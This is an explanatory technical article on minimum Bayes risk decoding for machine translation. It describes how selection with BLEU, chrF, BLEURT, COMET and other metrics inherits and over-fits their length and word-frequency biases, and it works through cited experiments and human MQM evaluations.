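# Minimum Bayes risk decoding with neural metrics: how selection inherits and over-fits a metric's biases

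## How minimum Bayes risk decoding chooses an output

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding chooses one text from the many that a language model could generate for a given input. The model samples a pool of outputs according to the probabilities it assigns them. A similarity metric compares each output with the others, and the system returns the one with the highest average similarity. The hope is that an output similar to most of the others is unlikely to contain an unusual error. Most of what researchers know about the method comes from machine translation, where professional translators have rated its results.

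Each output in the pool serves as both a candidate, which the system may return, and a pseudo-reference, which replaces the human translation that a metric normally needs for comparison. The metric used to compare outputs is called the utility metric. No such metric measures quality perfectly. One may score short outputs too highly, and another may favor common words. Because the choice depends only on the metric's scores, such a bias can determine which output the system returns, and scores on that metric then rise faster than quality does.

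### The trouble with the most probable output

The obvious alternative to minimum Bayes risk decoding is to return the model's most probable translation. A neural translation model builds a sentence from left to right out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial sentences, say ten, and extends them side by side. Both methods look for a high-probability sentence, but neither is guaranteed to find the most probable one, called the mode.

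Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search that finds the mode and ran it on the 2,169 sentences of an English-German test set. For 51.8% of them, the most probable translation was empty, with only an end-of-sentence token. On BLEU, a score out of 100 for word overlap with a human translation, exact search reached 2.1 and beam search 30.3. Beam search did better because it missed the mode for 57.7% of the sentences. Each additional token multiplies a translation's probability by a number below one, which puts long translations at a disadvantage, and for source sentences of more than 40 tokens the mode was nearly always empty. Ruling out empty translations did not solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be more than a quarter of the source's length, many were still less than half as long as they should have been.

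They took this as a failure of the models. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, put much of the blame on searching for the mode, which is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding. A sentence has many acceptable translations, and a model has to divide its probability among them. If forty paraphrases have a probability of 1% each and the empty string has 2%, the empty string is the mode, even though the paraphrases together are twenty times as probable.

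They measured how thinly the model spreads its probability by drawing 1,000 samples for each test sentence. Between English and German, these samples covered on average 6.9% to 9.1% of the total probability. For Nepali and Sinhala, where training data were scarce, they covered less than 1%. The empty string appeared among the samples for 2.8% to 33.3% of sentences, depending on the language pair, but then only about once in the 1,000 samples. The samples also matched the lengths of human translations fairly well, whereas beam search outputs were usually too short. The distribution therefore contains usable information that is lost when only the mode is kept. The model is still partly at fault, because a well-fitted one would be unlikely to give the empty string more probability than any single good translation.

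### From speech recognition to sampling

MBR decoding is older than neural translation. Speech recognisers of the 1990s returned the most probable word sequence, but evaluators counted wrong words. The most probable sequence is the most likely to be entirely correct, but another may contain fewer wrong words on average. In *Explicit Word Error Minimization in N-best List Rescoring*, Stolcke, Konig and Weintraub (1997) therefore chose the transcript with the lowest expected word error from a list of likely ones. In *Minimum Bayes-risk automatic speech recognition*, Goel and Byrne (2000) developed the approach under the name it still has. "Bayes risk" means expected loss, here the expected number of errors under the model's probabilities. In *Segmental Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Goel, Kumar and Byrne (2004) recount that such recognisers improved on the most-probable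 rule both when they rescored lists of transcripts and when they searched lattices, which are compact graphs of many transcripts.

In 2004 Kumar and Byrne, in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*, applied the rule to translation. For each Chinese sentence they took the 1,000 best English translations from a statistical system and picked the "consensus translation", the one closest on average to all the likely ones. For three of the four measures of closeness they tried, the decoder that selected with a measure also scored best on it, but the gains did not always carry over to other measures. Selecting with BLEU raised BLEU from 31.2 to 31.5 but made word error slightly worse. Selecting with a comparison of parse trees cut the tree error from 69.0% to 68.0% but lowered BLEU to 30.7. The differences are small. Kumar and Byrne presented the ability to tune a system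 to any metric as the method's attraction, but their results are also the earliest sign in translation that the gain is partly specific to the metric used for selection.

The list of 1,000 best translations misrepresents the model's distribution because it includes only the most probable ones. In 2020, Eikema and Aziz replaced it with 30 random samples per sentence. Their utility metric was METEOR, which measures word overlap and also counts matching stems and synonyms. On the Nepali and Sinhala test sets, MBR decoding scored 26.0 METEOR points to beam search's 24.3, but between English and German it lost by 34.4 to 37.1. Because they used METEOR for both selection and scoring, the comparison favours MBR decoding if anything. Larger pools and better metrics have since improved MBR decoding's results against beam search. By the time Jinnai published *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding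 for Automatic Speech Recognition* in 2025, the sampling form had outperformed beam search in translation, summarisation and image captioning, but speech recognition, where MBR decoding began, still used beam search.

### The rule and its stand-ins

Write *x* for the input, *h* for the hypothesis (the candidate under judgement), *r* for a reference, and *u(h, r)* for the score that the metric gives *h* when it compares it with *r*. If one knew how human translators would translate *x*, the best choice would be

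$$h^{*}=\arg\max_{h}\ \mathbb{E}_{r\sim P_{\text{human}}(r\mid x)}\big[u(h,r)\big]$$

that is, the output with the highest expected score against a translation drawn at random from those a human might write. One substitution is already in place, because *u* stands in for the quality that a human judge would see.

Nobody has the human distribution. The second formula puts the model's own distribution in its place:

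$$h^{\text{model}}=\arg\max_{h}\ \mathbb{E}_{r\sim P_{\text{model}}(r\mid x)}\big[u(h,r)\big]$$

This is harmless to the extent that the model translates as people do. But when most of its samples contain the same mistake, the consensus contains it too.

The expectation runs over every possible string, and so does the search for the best *h*. The version that runs on a computer averages over *N* sampled pseudo-references *r*₁ to *r*ₙ and searches only a finite set *H* of candidates:

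$$h^{\text{MBR}}=\arg\max_{h\in H}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}u(h,r_j)$$

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, go through the same steps, from the true distribution to the model to the sample average, and note that the candidates usually also serve as the pseudo-references. In their translation experiments, the same 256 samples served as both.

The sample average is the best understood of these substitutions. In their follow-up paper, *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Eikema and Aziz (2021) point out that it is an unbiased estimate of the expectation for any *N*, provided the pseudo-references are sampled from the model's unmodified distribution. Using pseudo-references from beam search, or from sampling methods that cut off improbable tokens, biases the estimate. Such outputs can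 still serve as candidates, since the candidates and pseudo-references need not be the same set.

Using separate sets of candidates and pseudo-references also reduces computation. With the same 405 samples in both roles, the metric runs 164,025 times per sentence. Scoring 1,005 candidates against 100 pseudo-references takes only 100,500 runs, and the resulting translations scored better on the metrics. A faster metric can also filter the candidates before a slower one is used for the final choice.

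Choosing the most probable output is a special case of minimum Bayes risk decoding. If *u* is 1 when two strings are identical and 0 otherwise, a candidate's expected utility equals its probability, so the rule selects the mode. On this view, the empty translation wins because exact matching gives no credit for near matches.

Eikema and Aziz also looked for over-fitting. They selected with BEER, a trained but non-neural metric, and tracked BLEU as the pool grew from 30 to 405. Both scores rose at a similar rate, which is some evidence against over-fitting. However, BEER matches characters and words and BLEU matches words, so a fault common to both would not have shown up.

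### Four candidates

Suppose the model has sampled four translations. A, B and C are paraphrases of one another, and D is badly wrong. The metric scores the similarity of A and B at 0.8, A and C at 0.7, B and C at 0.6, and D with each of the others at 0.2. The calculation leaves out each candidate's comparison with itself.

| Candidate | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | Average | Average with a bonus for C |
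|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | **0.567** | 0.567 |
| B | 0.8 | – | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.533 | 0.533 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | – | 0.2 | 0.500 | **0.600** |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | 0.200 | 0.200 |

A is selected because it has the highest score, 0.567. The method is good at rejecting candidates like D, even when the model assigns them the highest probability.

Now suppose the metric wrongly adds 0.1 whenever C is the hypothesis, perhaps because it favours translations of C's length. C's score rises to 0.600, so minimum Bayes risk decoding selects C, even though the translations themselves haven't changed.

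A larger pool reduces sampling noise but does not remove C's bonus. If the model had drawn B twice by luck, each copy of B would have had a perfect match in the pool, and B would have beaten A by 0.650 to 0.625. Such accidents even out over hundreds of samples. The bonus, however, is a constant 0.1 in every comparison in which C is the hypothesis, so it raises C's average by 0.1 however many pseudo-references there are. More samples can even do harm, because C wins every time in a very large pool, while A may win by luck in a small one.

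The bonus is an example of a metric's bias, a systematic preference that does not track quality. Selecting on the metric leads to over-fitting it. Suppose a human reference is as similar to each candidate as the rest of the pool is on average. An evaluator who scores the candidates against that reference with the same metric gets 0.600 for C and 0.567 for A, and reports a gain of 0.033. Without the bonus, C would score 0.500, which is 0.067 below A, so the reported gain comes from the metric's bias.

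An off-target metric, meaning one not used in the selection, would reveal the loss if it does not share the fault. Some papers also call the inflated gain "metric bias", which confuses the cause with its effect. Over-fitting can happen even without a constant preference, because picking the top score from a large pool favours any candidate whose score happens to be too high.

### How the metrics compute a score

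Overlap metrics count the pieces of text that a hypothesis and a reference share. For each length from one to four words, BLEU computes the fraction of the hypothesis's word sequences that occur in the reference, where each sequence in the reference can match only once. It combines the four fractions by a geometric mean and penalizes outputs that are too short. chrF compares short sequences of characters instead, so it penalizes differences in word endings less.

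Neither recognises paraphrases. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the reference is "people like foreign cars" and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". BLEU is also awkward for MBR decoding, which needs a score for each sentence. If a sentence has no four-word match with the reference, the geometric mean is zero, so users have to smooth the counts.

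BERTScore keeps the idea of matching but matches by meaning. A pretrained language model, BERT or a relative of it, turns each token into a vector that depends on the words around it. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Each token then pairs with its most similar token in the other sentence, and several tokens may pair with the same one. For a reference *r* and a hypothesis *h*, with vectors **r**ᵢ and **h**ⱼ scaled to length one,

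$$R=\frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\ \mathbf{r}_i^{\top}\mathbf{h}_j\qquad P=\frac{1}{|h|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\ \mathbf{r}_i^{\top}\mathbf{h}_j\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Recall *R* measures how well the hypothesis covers the reference, and precision *P* measures how well the reference supports the hypothesis. For example, a reference might have two tokens and a hypothesis three. The first reference token has similarities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4 to the three hypothesis tokens, and the second has 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. Recall is then (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. Precision is lower, at (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5)/3 = 0.73, because the third hypothesis token's highest similarity to a reference token is only 0.5. F1 is 0.79.

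The formula has two optional adjustments. One gives more weight to tokens that appear in fewer reference sentences. The other rescales scores so that random sentence pairs get values near zero, which makes the scores easier to interpret without changing the ranking. YiSi also uses embeddings, greedy matching and word weights, and can add a comparison of sentence structure.

BERTScore and YiSi compare learned embeddings using a hand-written matching rule. In *BLEURT*, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) instead feed the reference and the hypothesis into BERT together and train it to predict the rating a human would give. Because human ratings are scarce, they first trained it on about 6.5 million artificial sentence pairs, made by damaging or paraphrasing text from Wikipedia. They also warned that a metric trained on ratings from 2015 may fail to distinguish the best systems of 2019, because the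 outputs have moved away from its training data. This risk matters for selection because MBR decoding also shifts the outputs, towards whatever the metric scores highest.

COMET (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) also uses the source sentence. It encodes the source, hypothesis and reference separately with a multilingual model and averages each encoding into one vector. The main version uses a small network trained to predict human judgements from the hypothesis and reference vectors, together with products and differences of the three vectors. Another version was trained on pairs of translations in which people had preferred one. Sakai and colleagues note that COMET and BLEU are asymmetric, meaning that swapping the hypothesis and reference can change the score. The swap does not change BERTScore's F1.

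Google's MetricX is also trained by regression on human ratings, on a larger scale. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version built on Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters. It can score a translation against the source, a reference or both. Its score predicts the amount of error, so lower is better and MBR decoding selects the candidate with the lowest average.

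A quality estimation (QE) metric needs only the source and the output, and QE decoding keeps the candidate that the metric scores best. This requires running the metric only once per candidate, with no pseudo-references. But it also loses the consensus that MBR decoding gets by averaging a candidate's scores over pseudo-references. Without that averaging, an error in a candidate's single score is not diluted by other scores.

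MetricX is almost as accurate without a reference as with one. Its ranking of two English-German translations of the same sentence (better, worse or tied) agreed with the human ratings 55.45% of the time with a reference and 54.83% without. Both figures are modest, and ranking translations of one sentence is exactly what MBR and QE decoding use a metric for.

### How translators score with MQM

The most influential human ratings in this field follow Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) set the weights that became customary. Professional translators read each segment in the context of its document, mark up to five errors, and give each one a category and a severity. A minor error adds 1 point, a major error 5, and a minor punctuation error 0.1. A segment too garbled to annotate scores 25. Scores therefore range from 0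 to 25, and lower is better. A translation with one major and two minor errors scores 7. Each segment's final score in the study was the average over three raters.

Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 after trying values from 1 to 10, because it gave the most stable system rankings while still distinguishing between systems. Scales also differ between papers. Juraska and colleagues note that recent MQM scores have no cap, because segments are now as long as documents. The MQM data behind one version of COMET used a scale on which 100 is perfect.

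Ratings by crowd workers are cheaper and considerably worse. Crowd workers rated several machine systems level with or above human translations that the professionals clearly preferred, and metrics that use pretrained embeddings agreed with the professionals better than the crowd did. This helps to explain why neural metrics became attractive for choosing outputs as well as grading them. In the English-German part of the study, the three human translations scored between 0.75 and 1.41 and the seven machine systems between 2.02 and 2.99, so a few tenths of a point could move a system several places.

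## Length and word-frequency bias, from BLEU to neural metrics

Beam search produces translations that are too short on average, and they get shorter as the beam gets wider. In *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, Murray and Chiang (2018) widened the beam of a Russian-English system from 10 partial sentences to 1,000. The output shrank from 90% of the reference length to 31%, and 37.3% of the translations were empty. A narrow beam usually discards the empty translation early, before the probabilities of longer translations drop below its own. Engineers correct for length bias by dividing a translation's log-probability by its length or by adding a bonus for each word. Beam search also overuses words that are common in the training data and underuses rare ones.

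Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether MBR decoding would remove the length and word-frequency biases. They had good reason to expect it would, since MBR decoding tends to reject candidates that differ from most of the others, such as truncated translations, copies of the source, and hallucinations (fluent text unrelated to the source). MBR decoding did reduce copies and hallucinations, but both biases remained because the utility metrics were themselves biased.

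### The lengths each metric selected

Müller and Sennrich trained translation models on data from the Tatoeba Challenge, which covers many language pairs. They reported lengths for four pairs, ranging from Belarusian-Russian, with 70,000 training examples, to German-French, with 47 million. They drew pools of 5 to 100 samples for held-out test sentences and ran each MBR experiment twice. Their beam search baseline kept five partial translations at each step.

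The utility metrics were sentence-level versions of BLEU, METEOR and chrF. The β parameter in chrF sets the weight of recall against precision, with values above 1 favouring recall. The table gives the average output length in tokens.

| Output | Danish-Esperanto | Azerbaijani-English | Belarusian-Russian | German-French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 11.91 | 15.54 | 8.41 | 20.19 |
| Random sample | 11.73 | 15.15 | 8.29 | 19.99 |
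| Beam search, length-normalised | 11.61 | 14.45 | 8.23 | 19.62 |
| MBR with chrF-0.5 | 10.63 | 12.99 | 8.08 | 18.02 |
| MBR with chrF-1 | 11.48 | 14.16 | 8.18 | 19.40 |
| MBR with chrF-2 | 12.50 | 15.88 | 8.31 | 20.89 |
| MBR with chrF-3 | 13.01 | 16.92 | 8.45 | 21.93 |
| MBR with smoothed BLEU | 11.51 | 14.41 | 8.18 | 19.55 |
| MBR with METEOR | 12.23 | 15.29 | 8.26 | 20.38 |

The random samples were close to human length, so the model's distribution does not explain the differences. For German-French, chrF-0.5 selected translations 11% shorter than the references, while chrF-2 selected ones 3% longer. In all four language pairs, length rose with every increase in β. Only β changes between the chrF rows, so this is close to a controlled experiment and good evidence that MBR decoding inherits the length bias of its utility metric.

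Whether a metric selects translations longer or shorter than the human references is less predictable. chrF-2 and METEOR both weight recall more heavily than precision, but for Belarusian-Russian both selected translations slightly shorter than the references.

No utility metric came out best on every evaluation metric, and Müller and Sennrich could raise any evaluation score by selecting with a closely related metric. They had no human ratings of the outputs, so they could not say which length readers would prefer. They also warned that chrF-2's weighting is not necessarily the best for selection, although earlier work had found that chrF-2 agreed best with human judgements among the versions of chrF. A preference for recall may do little harm when a metric scores a few ordinary translations, but more when it selects one from a hundred.

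### How β decides the winner

A short example shows where the length bias comes from. With precision *P* and recall *R*, the F-score behind chrF is

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P+R}$$

This example uses words because they are easier to follow than chrF's character sequences. Suppose a pool holds a four-word translation and an eight-word translation that contains the same four words. The shorter one has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5 against the longer one, so it scores 0.556 at β = 2 and 0.833 at β = 0.5. The longer one has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 against the shorter one, so it scores 0.833 at β = 2 and 0.556 at β = 0.5. At β = 1 they tie at 0.667. MBR decoding therefore picks the eight-word translation at β = 2 and the four-word translation at β = 0.5, whether or not the four extra words are correct.

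The formula also tells us when an extra word pays. If *m* is the number of matching words and |*h*| and |*r*| are the lengths of the hypothesis and the reference, then

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,m}{|h|+\beta^2|r|}$$

An extra word always adds 1 to |*h*|, but it adds 1 to *m* only if it matches. On average, it raises the score only if its probability of matching is greater than *F*/(1 + β²), where *F* is the score without it. If *F* is 0.6, this threshold is 12% at β = 2, 30% at β = 1 and 48% at β = 0.5. Some words that raise a recall-weighted score on average will therefore lower a precision-weighted one.

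For β = 1, the threshold agrees with a result that Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved for classifiers in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. To maximise F1, a classifier should assign a label only if the label's probability is at least half the best achievable F1. The analogy is imperfect because MBR decoding chooses between whole samples and cannot add or delete a single word, but it can choose a sample that omits the doubtful word.

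Müller and Sennrich tried to remove the length preference by making their metrics symmetric. They scored each pair of translations in both directions and took the harmonic mean of the two scores. The outputs were still too short. Symmetrised chrF selected German-French translations that averaged 19.40 tokens, shorter than both the references and the output of length-normalised beam search.

For chrF, the algebra explains why symmetrising helped so little. Swapping the hypothesis and the reference swaps precision and recall, and the harmonic mean of the two scores is always F1, whatever the value of β. The symmetrised versions of chrF-1, chrF-2 and chrF-3 are therefore the same metric, and their output lengths are identical in all four language pairs. F1 weights precision and recall equally, but when the score is 0.6, adding a word that fewer than 30% of the samples contain still lowers it.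 Words for optional details, or for ideas that can be worded in many ways, often fall below that threshold. This may be why the outputs stayed short, though the study did not test it.

A metric's preference for brevity does not always shorten the output. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) reports a Romanian-English experiment with BLEU as the utility metric, in which the outputs averaged 100.04% of the reference length, compared with 101.58% for length-normalised beam search. The candidates came from low-temperature sampling, which favours probable tokens and makes the samples more alike. If the candidates hardly differ in length, even a strong length preference has little effect on output length. The paper suggests that MBR decoding may be partly immune to length bias when the metric does not introduce it, which fits the Tatoeba results.

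### Why rare words lose

Random sampling uses common and rare words at about the same rates as the training data. MBR decoding chooses from those same samples, but when Müller and Sennrich grouped tokens by their frequency in the training data, they found that it used the most common ones too often and the rare ones too seldom. The imbalance was smaller than with beam search.

They attribute this to the metrics rewarding surface similarity. Suppose that 70 of 100 samples contain "doctor" and 30 contain "physician", and that the samples are otherwise equally good. A candidate with "doctor" matches about 70 pseudo-references on this word and one with "physician" matches about 30, so MBR decoding selects "doctor". Over many such sentences, random sampling would use "physician" 30% of the time, while MBR decoding would never use it.

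Image captioning shows a similar narrowing of vocabulary. In *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation* (2019), MBR decoding with smoothed BLEU chose captions from lists of 100 beam search candidates. It produced more distinct captions than beam search (7,019 versus 4,150) but used fewer distinct words (560 versus 605).

Restoring the rare words can reduce translation quality. In the Tatoeba experiments, random sampling had the most faithful word frequencies but the worst translations. A metric that scores synonyms highly should weaken the bias against rare words, since "physician" would then score almost as well against a pseudo-reference with "doctor" as against one with "physician". MBR decoding with BLEURT, for instance, tends to choose wording that has a lower probability under the model.

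### Copied text and hallucinations

MBR decoding did much better against errors that only a minority of the samples shared. Müller and Sennrich replaced some of the translations in their training data with copies of the source sentences. When about 10% of the training examples were copies, beam search copied around half of the test sentences, while MBR decoding copied fewer than 10%. When copies made up between 5% and 25% of the training data, MBR decoding also translated much better than beam search, by more than 10 BLEU points for Arabic-German. As they acknowledge, the setting is artificial, because copies are easy to filter out of a training set.

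The test for hallucinations was more realistic. A German-English model trained on medical text translated software documentation, legal text, subtitles and the Koran. MBR decoding beat beam search in two of these four domains and produced fewer hallucinations. A translation counted as a hallucination if its chrF-2 score against the reference was below 0.01. The utility metric was also a version of chrF, so the hallucination measure is not fully independent of how the translations were selected. But a score that low means the translation shares almost nothing with the reference, so a small bias in chrF is unlikely to explain the result.

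These gains did not make MBR decoding better overall. On text like the training data, it came closer to beam search as the pool grew but did not overtake it. As in the four-candidate example, averaging rejects outliers but does not remove the metric's constant preference.

### Length bias in neural metrics

In that study, Müller and Sennrich tested only overlap-based utility metrics and left COMET to future work, so their results cannot show that neural metrics pass on a length bias. Others have since measured the length preferences of neural metrics directly.

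The most detailed measurements of length bias are of quality estimation (QE) metrics. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) joined consecutive segments of professionally edited translations into passages of one to five segments. They treated the translations as free of errors, so the longer passages should have scored as well as the shorter ones. Scores were on a scale of 0 to 100, on which a minor error takes off 4 points. The reference-free version of MetricX-24 scored the five-segment passages 4.0 to 8.0 points lower than the one-segment passages, depending on the language. CometKiwi, a reference-free metric based on COMET, scored them 1.5 to 5.6 points lower.

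This penalty matters most when comparing translations of different texts, for example to filter training data. A second experiment is more relevant to MBR and QE decoding, which compare translations of the same source. Zhang and colleagues had a language model rephrase translations to produce pairs that differed in length. To keep only pairs of equal quality, they filtered them with reference-based MetricX and then had two professional annotators per language judge each remaining pair. Both annotators considered 1,759 pairs equal in quality. An unbiased metric should prefer the shorter translation in half of them.

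| Metric, used without a reference | Shorter preferred, from English | Shorter preferred, into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET-XL | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash as judge | 40.6% | 42.2% |

The three trained metrics tended to prefer shorter translations, while Gemini, a general language model prompted to list errors, tended to prefer longer ones. With all languages and directions pooled, the trained metrics preferred the shorter translation 53% to 55% of the time, a small bias but too large to attribute to chance with so many pairs. The figures for single languages are much less certain, since most are based on fewer than 100 pairs. CometKiwi preferred the shorter English translation for 75.7% of the Japanese-English pairs, but the shorter German translation for only 41.8% of the English-German pairs.

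Zhang and colleagues attribute the penalty on longer passages to MetricX's training data, in which long translations without errors are rare, so the metric may have learned to associate length with errors. When they trained a version to predict errors per unit of length, the penalty shrank for passages of more than three segments, and agreement with human ratings stayed about the same. They did not report whether this training removed the preference for shorter paraphrases. Larger versions of MetricX were no less biased.

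References reduced the length penalty in MetricX-24 but did not remove it. One suggested explanation is that a reference indicates how long a good translation should be. Pseudo-references might do the same in MBR decoding if the samples have suitable lengths, as they did in the Tatoeba experiments. QE decoding would then be more exposed to length bias than MBR decoding.

Older tests on damaged translations support the same conclusion. *DEMETR* (2022) checks how often a metric scores an intact translation above a damaged one. When the damage was a missing phrase, COMET did so 95.5% of the time and BERTScore 94.2%, but the reference-free COMET-QE only 80.2%. When the damage was repeated words, COMET-QE was at least 99% accurate. A metric that detects additions more reliably than omissions favors short candidates, though repetition may simply be easier to detect.

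BERTScore's length preference depends on whether summaries are scored against the correct references. Guo and Vosoughi (2023), in *Length Does Matter*, paired machine-written summaries with references for other articles, so that a longer summary could not score better by covering more of the right content. With these mismatched references, moving a summary up ten percentiles in length lowered BERTScore by an estimated 0.42 to 1.12 points out of 100 on the three datasets and raised chrF by 0.63 to 0.95. With the correct references, BERTScore showed no consistent preference, rising slightly on two datasets and falling on the third. The correct pairing is closer to MBR decoding, in which all the samples respond to the same input.

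Other neural metrics favour longer text. *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (2023) found that most versions of BARTScore and GPTScore, which both use a language model's probabilities, gave higher scores to longer summaries when used without a reference. Neural metrics therefore don't all prefer short text, and anyone who selects with one has to measure its length preference.

### From scoring to selection

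None of these measurements involved choosing an output from a large pool. Zhang and colleagues warn that length bias can carry over into reranking, but they did not run a selection experiment, so it is only an inference that selection amplifies the bias.

A metric's slight preference for short candidates has a larger effect when it selects from a large pool, because the winner comes from the top of the score distribution, where a small advantage makes more difference. As a rough illustration, suppose a pool has 256 equally good candidates, half short and half long, and the metric's random errors are independent and normally distributed. If the metric prefers a short candidate to a long one 54% of the time, it would select a short one from the whole pool about 60% of the time. Real candidates resemble one another and vary in quality, so the true figure could be quite different.

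Even so, a length bias need not cancel the benefit of selection. In *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation*, Mrozinski, Kang and colleagues (2025) used a QE metric called SLIDE to choose among 32 translations of each document. BLEURT scores rose by 5.09 points overall and by 2.34 on the longest documents. The smaller gain on long documents may have causes other than length bias, and these gains were measured with BLEURT, not human ratings.

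The clearest evidence that selecting with a neural metric can change output length comes from chatbots. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (Wu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) sampled 30 answers to each question from five Llama models. One utility metric was SFR-Embedder, a neural network that represents each answer as a single vector, with similar answers getting similar vectors. MBR decoding with this metric selected much longer answers than greedy decoding produced. The share of answers that a GPT-4o judge preferred to GPT-4's, after a correction for length, fell by 1.4 percentage points. Selecting with Prometheus, a language model trained to grade answers, lengthened answers only slightly and raised that share by 3.6 points.

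Wu and colleagues did not measure how SFR-Embedder scores answers of equal quality but different length, so their experiment shows that length shifted after selection, but not how much of the shift came from a bias in the metric. Longer answers may simply cover more of what the other answers mention. The drop in quality also did not occur with every embedding model. In a smaller test on two of the Llama models, the Nomic embedder raised the length-corrected share by 1.6 points.

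## BLEURT as the utility metric, judged by translators

Müller and Sennrich had no human ratings of the translations their metrics selected. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) ran MBR decoding with five utility metrics, including two versions of BLEURT, and hired professional translators to mark errors in the results. In English-German translation, the translators found significantly fewer errors with BLEURT than with beam search. This was the strongest early evidence that selecting with a neural metric improves translations. In the same data, however, BLEURT scores rose much faster than quality.

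### Where the selection can go wrong

Freitag and colleagues set out three risks, which they call pitfalls:

- **Model quality.** The model may translate very differently from people.
- **Validity over references.** Developers test metrics with good human references. Many pseudo-references are poor, and the metric may be unreliable when it compares a candidate with them.
- **Validity over hypotheses.** The selected translation may be unlike anything on which developers trained or tested the metric. A high score, even against a real human reference, need not then mean high quality.

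An automatic test can detect problems with the model or the pseudo-references by scoring the selected translations against a real human reference, using the metric that selected them. If poor samples had misled the selection, this score should be no higher than that of beam search. The test cannot detect whether the metric overrates the selected translations, because it relies on that same metric, so detecting this requires human raters.

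Sellam and colleagues had simulated a milder version of this problem when they built BLEURT. They trained it on low-rated translations, tested it on high-rated ones, and gradually widened the gap between the two sets. Without pretraining on artificial sentence pairs, BLEURT soon agreed with human ratings less than BERTScore did, and then less than BLEU. With pretraining, it stayed ahead of both except in the most extreme split. But the test translations were ordinary system outputs, not ones selected from a large pool for their high BLEURT scores.

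### A thousand samples and nine translators

The translation models had 375 million parameters and were trained on about 57 million sentence pairs. For each sentence of a 2021 news test set, Freitag and colleagues drew 1,000 samples, which served as both candidates and pseudo-references. Scoring every candidate against every pseudo-reference takes a million metric evaluations per sentence. The utility metrics were smoothed BLEU, chrF, YiSi, and BLEURT versions 0.1 and 0.2.

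BLEURT v0.1 was trained on human ratings collected between 2015 and 2018. For v0.2, Freitag and colleagues added the 2019 ratings and some artificial examples, including random pairs of sentences. They wanted the metric to handle very bad translations better, since a pool of unfiltered samples contains many.

Nine professional translators rated the outputs with MQM, four for English-German and five for German-English. The test set had two human translations of each text. One was the reference for the automatic scores, and the translators rated the other alongside the machine outputs. The table gives the English-German results. Log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the whole translation, so values nearer zero mean more probable text.

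| Output | BLEU | YiSi | BLEURT v0.2 | Log-probability | MQM error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 31.5 | 84.7 | 75.6 | −38.0 | 0.388 |
| Beam search | 34.3 | 85.3 | 71.6 | −11.5 | 2.030 |
| MBR with smoothed BLEU | 34.7 | 85.4 | 70.5 | −11.2 | 1.855 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 85.7 | 71.4 | −13.2 | 2.139 |
| MBR with YiSi | 34.2 | 86.0 | 71.6 | −11.4 | 2.445 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.1 | 29.2 | 84.3 | 77.1 | −18.7 | 1.571 |
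| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 25.4 | 83.1 | 79.0 | −24.4 | 1.661 |

Compared with beam search, selecting with BLEURT cut the MQM error by 23% with v0.1 and 18% with v0.2. Both improvements were statistically significant. BLEU fell by 5.1 and 8.9 points, respectively, so a developer who relied on BLEU would have rejected the two best systems.

Translations chosen with BLEURT v0.2 had fewer major errors than those from beam search. Major errors fell from 151 to 98 for terminology that did not fit the context, from 70 to 58 for mistranslation, from 66 to 46 for awkward phrasing, and from 18 to 7 for omission. The drop in omissions suggests that BLEURT did not gain its advantage by selecting translations that leave things out.

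Selecting with a neural metric did not always reduce errors. In English-German, the translations that YiSi selected had the highest YiSi score but also the most errors in the table. In German-English, YiSi did slightly better than beam search, with an error score of 0.307 against 0.345. YiSi used an English BERT model to score English and a multilingual one to score German, which might explain the difference between the two directions, but the study did not test this.

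The German-English results favour BLEURT too, but only weakly. The error fell to 0.302 with v0.1 and 0.272 with v0.2, and neither difference from beam search was significant. Beam search made few errors in this direction, which left little room for improvement. The human translation scored 0.447, worse than every machine output, and Freitag and colleagues confirmed that it contained critical errors.

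The evidence for BLEURT therefore comes mainly from one language direction and one kind of translation model. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) used a newer model in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* and found that human raters scored translations selected with a single metric no higher than those from greedy decoding, although their human evaluation did not include BLEURT.

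### Probable and improbable wording

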